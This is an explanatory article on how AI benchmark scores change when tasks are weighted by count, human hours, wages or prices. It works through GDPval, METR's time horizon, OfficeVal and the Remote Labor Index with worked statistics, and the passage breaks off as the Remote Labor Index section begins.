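# Wage-Weighted and Time-Weighted Measures of AI Task Performance

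## What time weights and dollar weights measure

Researchers measure what an AI system can do by grading it on a set of tasks, called a benchmark. To combine the grades into one score, they have to decide how much each task counts. Usually each task counts equally, but tasks can also be weighted by the hours a person would need to do them or by the dollar value of that work. Forecasters who care about jobs or economic output tend to prefer hours or dollars, because equal weighting treats a five-minute lookup the same as a two-week design project.

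An example with invented figures shows how much time-weighted and dollar-weighted results can differ. A company gives an AI system four jobs. The system produces usable work on the contact list and the interviews but fails on the lease and the checkout page.

| Job | Hours a person needs | Hourly wage | Hours × wage | Market price | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a contact list | 2 | $20 | $40 | $50 | success |
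| Transcribe a batch of interviews | 12 | $20 | $240 | $200 | success |
| Review a lease | 3 | $80 | $240 | $350 | failure |
| Repair a web shop's checkout page the night before a sale | 3 | $60 | $180 | $400 | failure |
| Total | 20 | | $700 | $1,000 | |

The system did half of the jobs, which accounted for 70% of the hours, 40% of the labour cost and 25% of the total price. All four figures are correct measures of the same performance, and they differ because each weights the jobs differently.

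### The scores in words and symbols

The number that sets how much one task counts is its task weight. Give each task i a result sᵢ, running from 0 for failure to 1 for success, and a weight wᵢ. Every score in the example is then the same weighted average:

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The measures differ only in their weights. For task i, tᵢ is the human completion time (the hours a suitably skilled person needs without AI help), rᵢ is the hourly wage, and pᵢ is the price of the finished work.

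| Score | Weight of a task | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Count-weighted | 1 | 2 of 4 jobs, 50% |
| Time-weighted | tᵢ | 14 of 20 hours, 70% |
| Wage-weighted | tᵢ × rᵢ | $280 of $700, 40% |
| Price-weighted | pᵢ | $250 of $1,000, 25% |

People often call both the wage-weighted and the price-weighted score "dollar-weighted", even though the two differ by 15 points here. The term "automation rate" is also common and refers to a count-weighted score, the share of projects on which graders judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Some benchmarks skip the division. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines its scores for office tasks as plain sums, so the weighted ones are in hours or money.

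A plain count of passed tasks is sometimes enough. In a review of capability metrics, METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, tentatively suggests that this is so when every task is equally valuable, or when all AI systems find the tasks hard in the same order. In the second case, the system with more passes has also (roughly) passed every task its rivals passed, so it stays ahead under any weights. Real models come close to sharing the same order, but don't match it exactly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete.

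### Where the numbers come from

The direct way to measure how long a task takes a person is to pay people to do it and time them. Kwa and colleagues collected over 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, from professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, they defined the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For 21 of the 169 tasks, they had to estimate the length themselves.

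Completion time depends on both the task and the type of worker, so a time-weighted score depends on whom the researchers chose to time. When the same team gave contractors some issues from one of METR's own code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Leaving out failed attempts also makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

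Asking experts how long a task takes is easier than timing them. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked the experts who wrote the tasks how long each one takes in practice, and other members of the occupation checked the answers. They acknowledge that the experts may have guessed high or low. For the benchmark's 220 public tasks, their cost analysis uses an average of 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours), while their table of task characteristics gives 9.49 hours, so neither average should be treated as precise. Kwa and colleagues found some direct evidence that estimates differ from measured times. They compared annotators' estimates for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes from open-source projects, with the times of their own contractors, and found that the estimates were too low for the easiest tasks.

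The hourly wage normally comes from official statistics. Patwardhan and colleagues multiply a task's estimated hours by the median hourly wage that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes for the occupation. Researchers must also choose which wage to use. The median probably understates the market cost of GDPval's experts, who average 14 years of experience. For their only cost comparison, Kwa and colleagues use a single rate of $143.61 an hour, the average pay of a Google engineer at one grade.

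A wage-weighted score therefore still depends on time. At a given wage, a task that takes twice as long gets twice the weight, and any error in the hours causes an error in the dollar weight. If every task has the same wage, the wage cancels out and the wage-weighted score equals the time-weighted score. The two scores can differ only when wages differ, as in the example, where twelve hours of transcription and three hours of work on a lease each have a weight of $240.

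A price, by contrast, is the sum a buyer and a seller agree on for the finished work, often before either knows how many hours it will take. The shop's owner pays $400 for three hours of work because the sale starts in the morning. The price for the interviews is less than twelve hours' pay at the going wage, perhaps because many freelancers compete for such jobs and some will accept less. Urgency, bargaining power, the buyer's need and the seller's overheads all affect the price. Two buyers can pay different sums for the same file, and a price-weighted score will give the more expensive purchase more weight even though the labour was identical.

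Some benchmarks use real payments. SWE-Lancer consists of about 1,400 freelance software jobs from the marketplace Upwork, with payouts totaling more than $1 million. Often, nobody has bought the task, so experts must estimate its price, as they did for about four fifths of the tasks in OmegaUse-OfficeVal. Those experts based their estimates partly on typical pay for the work. An estimated price can therefore be close to a wage weight, and it is worth checking whether it is one before using it to draw conclusions about demand.

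### Weighting, ordering and scaling up

Besides weighting averages, researchers use hours and dollars to order tasks by difficulty and to scale a sample of tasks up to a whole workforce. Many disputes about "time versus dollars" come from confusing these uses, since an objection that rules out one may not apply to another.

A time-weighted score counts an hour of a lawyer's work the same as an hour of a typist's, although the lawyer's hour is worth more. Weighting by wages is the natural fix, but a benchmark can include dollar values without weighting by them. GDPval gives every task a dollar value, yet its headline figure is an unweighted percentage, so a $15 task counts as much as a $4,000 one. For Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 paper, graders rated 47.6% of deliverables at least as good as the human expert's.

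Ordering is the job that hours do in METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task duration, in human expert time, at which an AI agent should succeed with a stated reliability. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has even odds on tasks that take people two hours, better odds on shorter ones and worse odds on longer ones. METR (2026) gives the general formula for a success rate q, where H is the horizon and β a number, fitted to each model's record, for how sharply success falls as tasks get longer:

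H(q) = H(50%) × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a model that succeeds half the time on long tasks may be dependable only on much shorter ones.

The time horizon does not give long tasks extra weight. In the fit, Kwa and colleagues weight a task by one over the square root of the number of similar tasks in its family, and its length only determines its place on the difficulty scale. The objection that lawyers and typists are paid differently therefore does not apply to the time horizon. Evidence that long tasks are often easy for AI would undermine it. For example, a transcription job that takes a person twelve hours may be easy for a speech model. A time-weighted score would correctly credit the model with twelve hours of work, but the time horizon's difficulty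 scale would rank the job as harder than it is. Calculating the same threshold with tasks ordered by dollar value instead of length gives a dollar horizon, which requires the parallel assumption that more expensive tasks are harder for AI.

A time horizon is the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. It is not how long the AI can work on its own (METR, 2026), though the word "horizon" can suggest that. The AI usually finishes far sooner than a person would.

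The relevant quantity for scaling up is an occupation's wage bill, which is the number of people in it times their average pay. Patwardhan and colleagues use wage bills to choose their occupations. They multiply employment by mean annual salary, or by the hourly wage times 2,080 hours a year where the statistics give only hourly pay. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Multiplying this total by the 47.6% above gives a poor estimate, $1.4 trillion, of the work AI could do. The public set holds five tasks from each occupation regardless of how many people it employs, so the 47.6% average is not weighted by wage bill. The tasks are also self-contained and done at a computer. They leave out manual work, conversations with colleagues and anything that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge, although people in these occupations are partly paid for such work.

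Scaling up properly would require a success rate for each occupation, measured on tasks that mirror how its members spend their paid hours, with each rate weighted by the occupation's wage bill. METR's suite cannot supply these rates either, and its designers did not intend it to. Kwa and colleagues chose tasks that draw on skills from software engineering and research. METR (2026) acknowledges that a later update of the suite had no rigid selection criteria and that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Applying a software horizon to other work is even riskier, since METR (2026), using the same method, reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision.

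### What hours and dollars leave out

None of these weights measures value to the user. Suppose the shop would lose $5,000 in profit if its checkout page stayed down. The repair then costs $180 in labour, sells for $400 and is worth up to $5,000 to the owner. A willing buyer presumably expects the repair to be worth at least its price, so the price is a lower bound on that expected value, which could be much higher. A wage does not provide even a lower bound, because well-paid work can produce something nobody uses, such as a report that is never read.

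Value also need not rise in proportion to the score. A five-point gain in reliability counts the same in a weighted average wherever it starts, but METR points out in its review of metrics that going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%.

None of the scores defined above counts the cost of an error. Each gives a failed task zero, the same as a task the AI never attempted. A bad lease review that the company relies on can cost many times the lawyer's fee, and no choice of positive weights can account for that loss. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human version, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", but about 3% of the failures were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. They state that their cost analysis does not capture such mistakes. METR's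 suite has a related gap, since very few of its tasks penalize a single mistake.

The weights also leave out the cost of running the AI, because their hours and dollars measure the human's work. Researchers have to add that cost separately. Kwa and colleagues did so and found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what the engineer would have cost. Their comparison omits the cost of having a person check the result, which Patwardhan and colleagues include. In their simplest scenario, an expert tries the model once, reviews the output and redoes the job by hand if it falls short. The expected cost is therefore the model's fee, plus the cost of the review, plus the human cost of the task times the chance of failure. The task costs $361 by hand on average, and a review costs $86. With GPT-5's win rate of 39.0%, the total is about $307, a saving factor of 1.18. Counting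 only the model's fee would give a factor of 474. With the older GPT-4o's win rate of 12.5%, the total is about $402, so the expert would have spent less by doing the task without the model.

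## How the choice of weight changes which tasks count

Switching from hours to labour cost lowered the AI system's score from 70% to 40% for the company with four jobs. With other tasks, the same switch could raise the score or leave it unchanged, depending on how the average hourly pay for work the AI can do compares with that for work it can't.

### From hours to dollars

In the notation introduced above, with Σ for a sum over all tasks, the wage-weighted score is

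W = Σtᵢrᵢsᵢ / Σtᵢrᵢ

A few steps of algebra link it to the time-weighted score, T. Divide the top and bottom by the total hours. The bottom is now r̄, the average wage for an hour of work in the set. The top is the average, over the same hours, of wage times success. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The top is therefore r̄ × T plus the covariance of wage and success, and dividing by r̄ leaves

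W = T + Covₜ(r, s) / r̄

The subscript t indicates that each task counts by its hours:

Covₜ(r, s) = Σtᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)(sᵢ − T) / Σtᵢ

The wage-weighted score is the time-weighted score plus a correction for any tendency to succeed more on better-paid or worse-paid hours. The correction is zero if every task has the same wage or if success doesn't tend to rise or fall with wages. The two scores can be equal even when success depends on pay. For example, an AI that does well on tasks with middling wages and badly on tasks at both extremes can have a covariance of zero. Only relative wages affect the score. A 10% raise for everyone doesn't change it, because the covariance and r̄ increase by the same factor.

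When each result is a plain success or failure, the correction has a simpler form:

W − T = T × (1 − T) × (average wage of solved hours − average wage of failed hours) / r̄

For the company's four jobs, the average wage was $20 for the solved hours, $70 for the failed hours and $35 for all hours. The correction is 0.7 × 0.3 × (−$50) / $35, or −30 percentage points, which is the difference between the time-weighted score of 70% and the wage-weighted score of 40%. Replacing the wage with the price per hour (pᵢ/tᵢ) in this calculation gives the price-weighted score.

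The factor T × (1 − T) is largest when the AI can do half of the hours and shrinks toward zero as that share approaches 0% or 100%. At a time-weighted score of 95%, a given relative difference in pay produces a gap only about a fifth as large as it would at 50%. The choice between hours and dollars therefore matters most for AI systems with mid-range scores.

### From counts to hours

The same algebra links the time-weighted score to the count-weighted score, C. Each task now counts once in the covariance, and t̄ is the average length of a task:

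T = C + Cov(t, s) / t̄

The time-weighted score is higher if the AI tends to succeed on longer tasks and lower if it tends to succeed on shorter ones. An invented set of three tasks illustrates both corrections.

| Task | Hours | Hourly wage | Labour cost | Result | Share of count | Share of hours | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 10 | $25 | $250 | solved | 33.3% | 62.5% | 38.5% |
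| Contract review | 2 | $100 | $200 | failed | 33.3% | 12.5% | 30.8% |
| Software fix | 4 | $50 | $200 | solved | 33.3% | 25.0% | 30.8% |
| AI's score | | | | | 66.7% | 87.5% | 69.2% |

Weighting tasks by hours instead of counting them equally raises the score from 66.7% to 87.5%. This 20.8-point increase is the covariance of task length and success (1.11) divided by the average task length (5.33 hours). Weighting by dollars instead of hours lowers the score from 87.5% to 69.2%. This change of −18.3 points is the hour-weighted covariance of wage and success (−$7.42) divided by the hour-weighted average wage ($40.63). Both results match the scores calculated directly.

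The count-weighted and wage-weighted scores are less than three points apart, but only because two large corrections nearly cancel. The AI did the long tasks, so weighting by hours raises its score, but those tasks paid poorly, so weighting by wages lowers it. With a different mix of tasks, both corrections could have moved the score in the same direction. The two scores may therefore agree on one benchmark and disagree on another, even for the same AI.

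A task's share of the total weight is the number of points that solving it adds to the score. If the AI had also solved the contract review, its score would have risen by 33.3 points by count, 12.5 by hours and 30.8 by dollars. Dollar weights can be more even than hour weights, as they are here, because the task with the highest hourly wage is also the shortest.

### How a few tasks come to dominate

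Most benchmarks have far more than three tasks, but a small fraction of the tasks can still account for most of the weight. This is easy to check for GDPval because Patwardhan and colleagues publish summary statistics for hours and dollars, both for the 220 public tasks (the gold subset) and for the full set of 1,320, which has 30 tasks from each occupation.

GDPval's dollar values are wage weights (estimated hours times the occupation's median wage), so two tasks from the same occupation differ in value only if they differ in length. Dividing the mean task value by the mean task length gives r̄ from the formula above, about $42 an hour for the public set and $45 for the full set. Both figures are approximate because GDPval's published averages are not fully consistent.

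The median task in the full set takes 4 hours, while the longest takes 605, or about 15 working weeks. The median value of a task is $147.31, and the highest is $32,028.70. Wages vary much less, so most of the spread in dollar values comes from differences in hours.

The published quartiles limit the share of the hours that the shorter tasks can account for. In the full set, a quarter of the tasks take 2 hours or less, the next quarter up to 4 hours and the one after that up to 8. If every one of these tasks took the maximum time for its quarter, they would total 4,620 of the set's roughly 11,400 hours, so the longest quarter must account for at least 59% of the hours. By the same reasoning, the most valuable quarter accounts for at least 63% of the dollars, and an AI that could do exactly the cheaper half of the tasks would score 50% by count but at most 14% by dollars.

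Survey statisticians have a standard measure of this concentration, because they often need to give some respondents more weight than others. Ferreira (2026), in *weightflow*, a paper on software for survey weights, gives the formula, which goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish. Applied to a benchmark of n tasks, it gives the effective number of tasks, meaning how many equally weighted tasks would give the same statistical precision:

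effective number = n / (1 + CV²) = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. When all n tasks have equal weight, CV is zero and the effective number of tasks is n. If one task had all the weight, the effective number would be 1. The three tasks in the example have an effective number of 2.1 when weighted by hours and almost 3 when weighted by dollars.

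For GDPval, the means, SDs and set sizes below are the published ones, and the remaining columns are calculations from the published figures.

| Set and weight | Tasks | Mean | SD | CV | Effective number | Largest task's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public set, hours | 220 | 9.49 h | 13.75 h | 1.45 | 71 | 4.8% |
| Public set, dollars | 220 | $398.46 | $599.45 | 1.50 | 67 | 4.7% |
| Full set, hours | 1,320 | 8.63 h | 24.70 h | 2.86 | 144 | 5.3% |
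| Full set, dollars | 1,320 | $391.44 | $1,296.67 | 3.31 | 110 | 6.2% |

With equal weights, each task in the full set would count for less than 0.08% of the score. The longest task accounts for about 5% of all hours, and the most valuable task accounts for about 6% of all dollars. Solving or failing the most valuable task can move the dollar score by about six points, enough to change the order of two models with similar scores. The average task in the full set takes 8.6 hours, but the average is about 79 hours when tasks are weighted by their length (the mean length times 1 + CV², where CV is the coefficient of variation of task length).

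The full set has six times as many tasks as the public set, but its effective number of tasks is only about twice as large when weighted by hours and 1.6 times as large when weighted by dollars, mainly because of its extreme tasks. Without the 605-hour task, the effective number by hours would rise from 144 to about 216. The longest task in the public set takes 100 hours, so anyone who had seen only that set would have badly underestimated the spread in task length. Another sample of professional work might contain an even longer task, so the effective number is uncertain.

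This concentration also makes a score depend on the estimated lengths of a few tasks. If the 605-hour task really took 300 hours, its share of the hours would fall from 5.3% to 2.7%. The same relative error on a four-hour task would make almost no difference.

Some benchmarks have less extreme weights. Zhou and colleagues chose 100 office tasks with an average length of 2.32 hours and a maximum of 8.35, so the longest task accounts for 3.6% of the total hours. The longest task in GDPval's full set has a larger share, even though that set has 13 times as many tasks. Zhou and colleagues also publish a time and a price for every task, and they point out that GDPval's public release omits these labels. Without them, outsiders can work out GDPval's effective number from the summary tables but can't calculate a model's exact time-weighted score.

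The tables still give a rough estimate of how far weighting could move that score. Switching from task counts to hours changes the score by the correlation between task length and success, times the coefficient of variation of the hours, times the standard deviation of success. For pass-or-fail results near 50%, that standard deviation is about 0.5, so a correlation of only −0.1 would lower the score by about 7 points on the public set and 14 on the full set. Weighting by hours probably does lower the score, since Patwardhan and colleagues find that win rates are highest on tasks of up to two hours and fall steadily with length.

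### Wider confidence intervals

Forecasters want to know how well an AI does the work that these tasks represent, not just the tasks themselves, so the choice of tasks adds uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing language models, describes a benchmark result as a noisy estimate of such an underlying quantity. Another sample of tasks would have given another score, and the usual 95% confidence interval gives a range for this sampling error.

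Pollsters face the same problem when they weight their respondents. As *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) explains, the effective sample size can replace the actual one in the formula for the standard error. Applied to GDPval's sets, with an invented score of 50% and a plain pass or fail for each task, this gives the following margins:

| Set | Equal weights | Hour weights | Dollar weights |
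|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 220 tasks | ±6.6 points | ±11.6 points | ±11.9 points |
| Full, 1,320 tasks | ±2.7 points | ±8.2 points | ±9.3 points |

Weighting by hours makes the interval about 1.8 times as wide as equal weighting does on the public set, and three times as wide on the full set. The full set of 1,320 tasks weighted by hours therefore gives a less precise score than the public set of 220 tasks counted equally. But the equal-weighted score measures performance across tasks regardless of how long they take, so its precision doesn't make it a better answer to a question about hours.

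Grading the same tasks repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each public task and had three experts grade every output, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model but still only 220 tasks. If all nine grades for a task always agreed, the correct margin would be ±6.6 points, but treating the grades as independent would give ±2.2. *evalci* cites earlier work in which standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item were more than three times the naive ones. Repeated grading reduces the noise in the result for the 605-hour task, but can't show how the AI would do on other tasks of that length.

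Kish's formula is also only an approximation. *balance* (2023), a paper on another package for survey weights, notes that the formula assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome. Little and Vartivarian, in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, add that it assumes roughly constant variance. Benchmarks probably violate both assumptions, because success tends to fall as tasks get longer. If an AI solves 10% of the long tasks, the variance of a single result on them is 0.09, compared with 0.25 at a 50% success rate, so the formula would overstate the error. It would understate the error for a stronger AI that solves nearly all the short tasks and half of the long ones.

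With results for each task, researchers can avoid these assumptions by using the actual weights and outcomes:

standard error² ≈ Σwᵢ²(sᵢ − S)² / (Σwᵢ)²

They can also use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the tasks at random, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. Neither method works well when a few tasks carry most of the weight. The 605-hour task would be missing from about 37% of the bootstrap samples and appear twice or more in others, so the scores would depend heavily on how often it was drawn. If the AI happened to fail all of the longest tasks, both methods could give too narrow an interval, because the data would not show how much a success on one of them would change the score.

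### Caps, logarithms and bands

A common remedy in surveys is to cap the weights, so that no respondent counts for more than a set maximum. Ferreira lists several ways to choose the cap, including setting it by hand and using a rule of thumb called Tukey's far-out fence, which is the upper quartile plus three times the distance between the lower and upper quartiles. For the hours in GDPval's full set, that gives 8 + 3 × (8 − 2) = 26 hours. Even in the worst case consistent with these quartiles, this cap would raise the effective number of tasks from 144 to at least 450.

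Capping the hours makes the score more precise, but the score no longer represents a share of the hours, because a 26-hour task and a 605-hour task have the same weight. In the three-task example, a cap of 5 hours lowers the score from 87.5% to 81.8%. A cap of 2 makes all the weights equal, which lowers the score to the count-weighted 66.7%. Each tighter cap removes more of the difference that the time-weighted score was meant to capture. *Design Sensitivity and Its Implications for Weighted Observational Studies* (2023) describes a related problem in a different setting, where researchers drop the units with extreme weights. If those units also have high outcomes, dropping them may weaken the correlation between weight and outcome.

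Capping can therefore make a score more precise but also more biased. Potter's method, which Ferreira also lists, accounts for both effects by choosing the cutoff that minimises an estimate of squared bias plus variance. Suppose an AI has a time-weighted score of 40% on GDPval's full set and has failed the 605-hour task. Reducing only that task's weight, to 26 hours, raises the score to 42.1% even though the AI has done no more work. By Kish's formula, the standard error falls from 4.1 to 3.3 points. If the whole 2.1-point shift is bias, the combined error is 4.0 points, barely better than before. Capping would help more if the AI's success didn't depend on task length, but then the count-weighted score would already be a good estimate of the time-weighted one.

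Weighting by the logarithm of the hours also shrinks the largest weights, but the result depends on the unit. In the three-task example, the score is 84.2% with the logarithm of hours and 71.3% with the logarithm of minutes. With hours, a one-hour task has a weight of zero and a half-hour task has a negative weight, so solving the half-hour task would lower the score. Adding 1 before taking the logarithm avoids negative weights, but the score still changes with the unit. The unit doesn't affect the score with ordinary hour weights, because converting them to minutes multiplies every weight by 60 and the factor cancels.

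Logarithmic weights are also hard to interpret. If length is measured in minutes, GDPval's 605-hour task would count for less than two tasks of median length, despite containing about 150 times as much work as one of them. The score would be close to the count-weighted score but harder to explain. METR's time horizon also uses the logarithm of length, but only to order tasks, so changing the unit shifts the scale and leaves the fitted curve unchanged.

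Researchers can instead report success rates separately for bands of task length, as Patwardhan and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues do alongside their overall results. This shows where the AI succeeds and lets readers apply their own weights. Suppose an AI solves 60% of the tasks that take up to 8 hours and 30% of the longer ones. The time-weighted estimate is 54% for an occupation that spends 80% of its hours on the shorter tasks, and 42% for one that spends 40% of its hours on them. A single benchmark score would reflect only the mix of tasks that the benchmark's designers collected.

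Splitting results into bands by task length replaces the single headline score with several, each based on fewer tasks. Four equal bands of GDPval's public set would have 55 tasks each, with a margin of error of about ±13 points at a 50% success rate. In the full set, a band for all tasks over 8 hours would include tasks of up to 605 hours, so an average that counts each task equally would reveal little about performance on the longest ones. Reweighting the bands is exact only if success within each band is unrelated to length. Despite these limits, bands are usually a better supplement to a time-weighted score than caps or logarithms, because they leave the original weights unchanged and show how much evidence there is at each length.

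A new benchmark can avoid extreme weights by drawing tasks with probability proportional to their hours. Long tasks then appear more often, so a plain average of the results estimates the time-weighted score. Tasks drawn this way from GDPval's full set would average about 79 hours, and 220 of them would contain about 17,000 hours of work. An ordinary random sample weighted by hours would need about 2,000 tasks for the same precision, with the same total hours. Drawing by hours therefore saves money if the main cost is writing and checking tasks, but not if it is paying people to complete them.

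## Benchmarks that report scores under more than one weight

Few benchmarks publish results for the same AI systems under more than one weight. OmegaUse-OfficeVal (OfficeVal), the set of 100 office tasks from Zhou and colleagues, scores each model by count, by hours and by price. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports how many freelance projects each AI system completed and how much those projects had cost. On both benchmarks the ranking changes with the weight, but some changes depend on very few tasks.

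### How OfficeVal sets its times and prices

Zhou and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu asked office workers to propose tasks from their own jobs. Experts cut the 1,715 proposals to 100, keeping those that were long and demanding but within a junior employee's abilities. Requests include putting a choir's members and competition songs into a spreadsheet and fitting three screenshots onto one page.

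To measure completion times, the team hired 20 annotators and had at least two of them do each task without help from a language model. An expert checked the work and sent it back if it was faulty. Time spent on revisions counted toward the completion time. If the slower person took more than 1.3 times as long as the faster one, a third person did the task. The recorded time is the average of the two shortest valid times.

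A third attempt can therefore lower the recorded time but not raise it. If the first two people take 2 and 3 hours, the average is 2.5 hours. A third time of 2.2 hours lowers it to 2.1, and a third time of 4 hours leaves it at 2.5. Tasks on which people's speeds differ a lot thus tend to get slightly less weight. The annotators also had a reason to hurry, since speed raised their scores and the best-scoring quarter each day earned 1.5 times the base salary.

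The prices are less direct. For about 20% of the tasks, the office workers supplied an "explicit" price, based on what similar jobs had cost them on outsourcing platforms and not on a payment for the task itself. For the rest, three experts each estimated a price, and the final price is the average of their estimates. If the highest or lowest estimate is at least twice as far from the middle one as the other is, Zhou and colleagues discard it as an outlier and average the remaining two. Estimates of $4, $5 and $9 give a price of $4.50 instead of $6.

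This rule discards estimates too readily. Suppose the three estimates are random draws from a uniform range, with no real outliers. The middle one is then equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two, so two times in three it falls in the lowest or highest third of that gap and the rule applies. If experts' estimates skew high, as prices often do, the rule will mostly remove the highest estimate and so lower the price.

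The average OfficeVal task takes 2.32 hours and is priced at $6.86, or just under $3 an hour. GDPval's wage weights average about $42 an hour, so a dollar of OfficeVal work represents far more labour than a dollar of GDPval work. This doesn't distort comparisons within OfficeVal, where only relative prices matter.

### Partial credit and the human baseline

Programs grade the finished files. A file must first pass every usability check, such as opening properly and remaining editable, or the task scores zero. It then earns 1, 3 or 5 points for each requirement it meets and loses 1, 3 or 5 points for each piece of damage, such as a broken layout. The task score is the net total divided by the maximum possible, with negative totals counted as zero. A file that earns 12 of 20 points and loses 5 for damage scores 35%.

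In OfficeVal, each item's points depend on how long a person would take to do or repair it and how difficult that would be. Even the count-weighted score therefore gives more weight to longer and harder items within a task.

Zhou and colleagues use the highest-scoring human submission for each task as the human baseline. An expert had accepted every submission, but on 29% of the tasks even the best one scored zero. The expert could not check every detail, and the grading programs are evidently stricter. The recorded hours therefore measure how long people took to satisfy the expert, and earning full marks would presumably have taken longer.

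### Five models under three weights

The team tested five models, all from Chinese developers, with the same software for running commands and editing files. The published weighted scores are sums in hours and dollars. The last two columns show these sums divided by the total hours (232.4) and the total price ($685.60), which puts them on the same scale as the count-weighted score.

| | Count-weighted score | Hours credited | Dollars credited | Time-weighted score | Price-weighted score |
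|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 27.79% | 54.45 | $144.61 | 23.4% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.91% | 30.13 | $93.51 | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.51% | 34.73 | $106.50 | 14.9% | 15.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.00% | 31.29 | $95.96 | 13.5% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.48% | 27.14 | $79.33 | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.82% | 30.81 | $76.97 | 13.3% | 11.2% |

GLM-5.2 ranks first by count, fourth by hours and third by price. Qwen3.7-Plus ranks first on both weighted scores, hours and price. MiniMax M3 ranks last by count and by price, but third by hours.

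The published numbers are easy to misread without the division. When tasks are weighted by hours, GLM-5.2's score falls from 17.9% to 13.0%, although the published figures rise from 17.91 to 30.13. Every score in the table falls, because both people and models tend to do worse on OfficeVal's longer tasks. MiniMax M3's score falls by only about half a point, so it overtakes two models that scored higher when every task counted equally.

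The size of the gap between models and people also depends on the weight. Here is each model's score as a percentage of the human baseline's, calculated from the same figures:

| | By count | By hours | By price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 64% | 55% | 65% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 63% | 64% | 74% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61% | 57% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 50% | 55% |
| MiniMax M3 | 50% | 57% | 53% |

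Weighting tasks by hours puts GLM-5.2 further behind people and brings MiniMax M3 closer to them. Even on one benchmark, then, whether AI looks weaker when long tasks count for more depends on the model.

When tasks are weighted by price instead of hours, GLM-5.2's score goes back up from 55% to 65% of the human score, mostly because the human score falls from 23.4% to 21.1%. That fall accounts for about two thirds of the change in the ratio, while GLM-5.2's own score rises only from 13.0% to 13.6%. By the covariance formula, people must have done worse on tasks with a high price per hour. One possible reason is that the experts considered a task's complexity when estimating its price, so the tasks with a high price per hour may be the ones that looked hardest.

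Dollar sums can also be compared with running costs. Running GLM-5.2 on all 100 tasks cost about $148, more than the $93.51 of work it got credit for. MiniMax M3 cost about $176 for $76.97 of credit, while Qwen3.7-Plus cost about $22 for $106.50. People cost $685.60 for $144.61 of credit, so every model was cheaper than people per dollar of credited work. But a buyer might pay nothing for a file that meets a third of the requirements, so the credited dollars probably overstate what the work could be sold for. MiniMax M3 took 2.28 hours per task, almost as long as the human average of 2.32, although Zhou and colleagues describe the models as substantially faster than people.

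### How much 100 tasks can show

Zhou and colleagues report no error bars, but the distribution of task scores implies a minimum margin of error. GLM-5.2 averaged 17.91%, scoring above 50% on 14 tasks and zero on at least 38. Its task scores therefore have a standard deviation of at least 16.6 points, so the 95% margin of error on its count-weighted score is at least ±3.3 points.

Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise than this margin suggests, because a hard task can lower both scores. But GLM-5.2 leads Qwen3.7-Plus by only 0.4 points, which would be statistically significant only if the difference between their scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points or less across tasks. The models would need nearly identical scores on almost every task, which is very unlikely because GLM-5.2 does best on engineering tasks and Qwen3.7-Plus on business operations. The count-weighted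 results therefore don't show which model is better.

Weighted by hours, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.2 are within 1.2 hours of each other. The longest task takes 8.35 hours, so scoring 15 points higher on that task alone would have moved GLM-5.2 from fourth place to second. A similarly small change could also have moved MiniMax M3 out of third place.

Qwen3.7-Plus has a larger lead on the weighted scores, about 1.5 points over Kimi K2.6 whether tasks are weighted by hours or by price. The two leads are not independent evidence, because longer tasks usually have higher prices. Most of the task prices are also estimates, and GLM-5.2 trails Kimi K2.6 by only $2.45 out of $685.60, so modest pricing errors could reverse their order in the price-weighted ranking.

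Under every weight, Qwen3.7-Plus is at or near the top and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is in the bottom two. The human baseline leads all five models by at least 9.9 points when scored by count, 8.5 by hours and 5.6 by price. Part of that lead comes from choosing the best human submission for each task after grading. Giving each model its best of two or three attempts would make the comparison fairer. Zhou and colleagues released the tasks, times, prices and grading programs, so others can rerun the models and calculate the missing error bars.

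### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index has much larger tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built it from 240 freelance projects. They bought most of these from freelancers on Upwork as samples of past work. Each project has a brief, any files needed for the work, and the professional's deliverable. Projects include 3D animations of earbuds, floor plans for an apartment, and a browser game.

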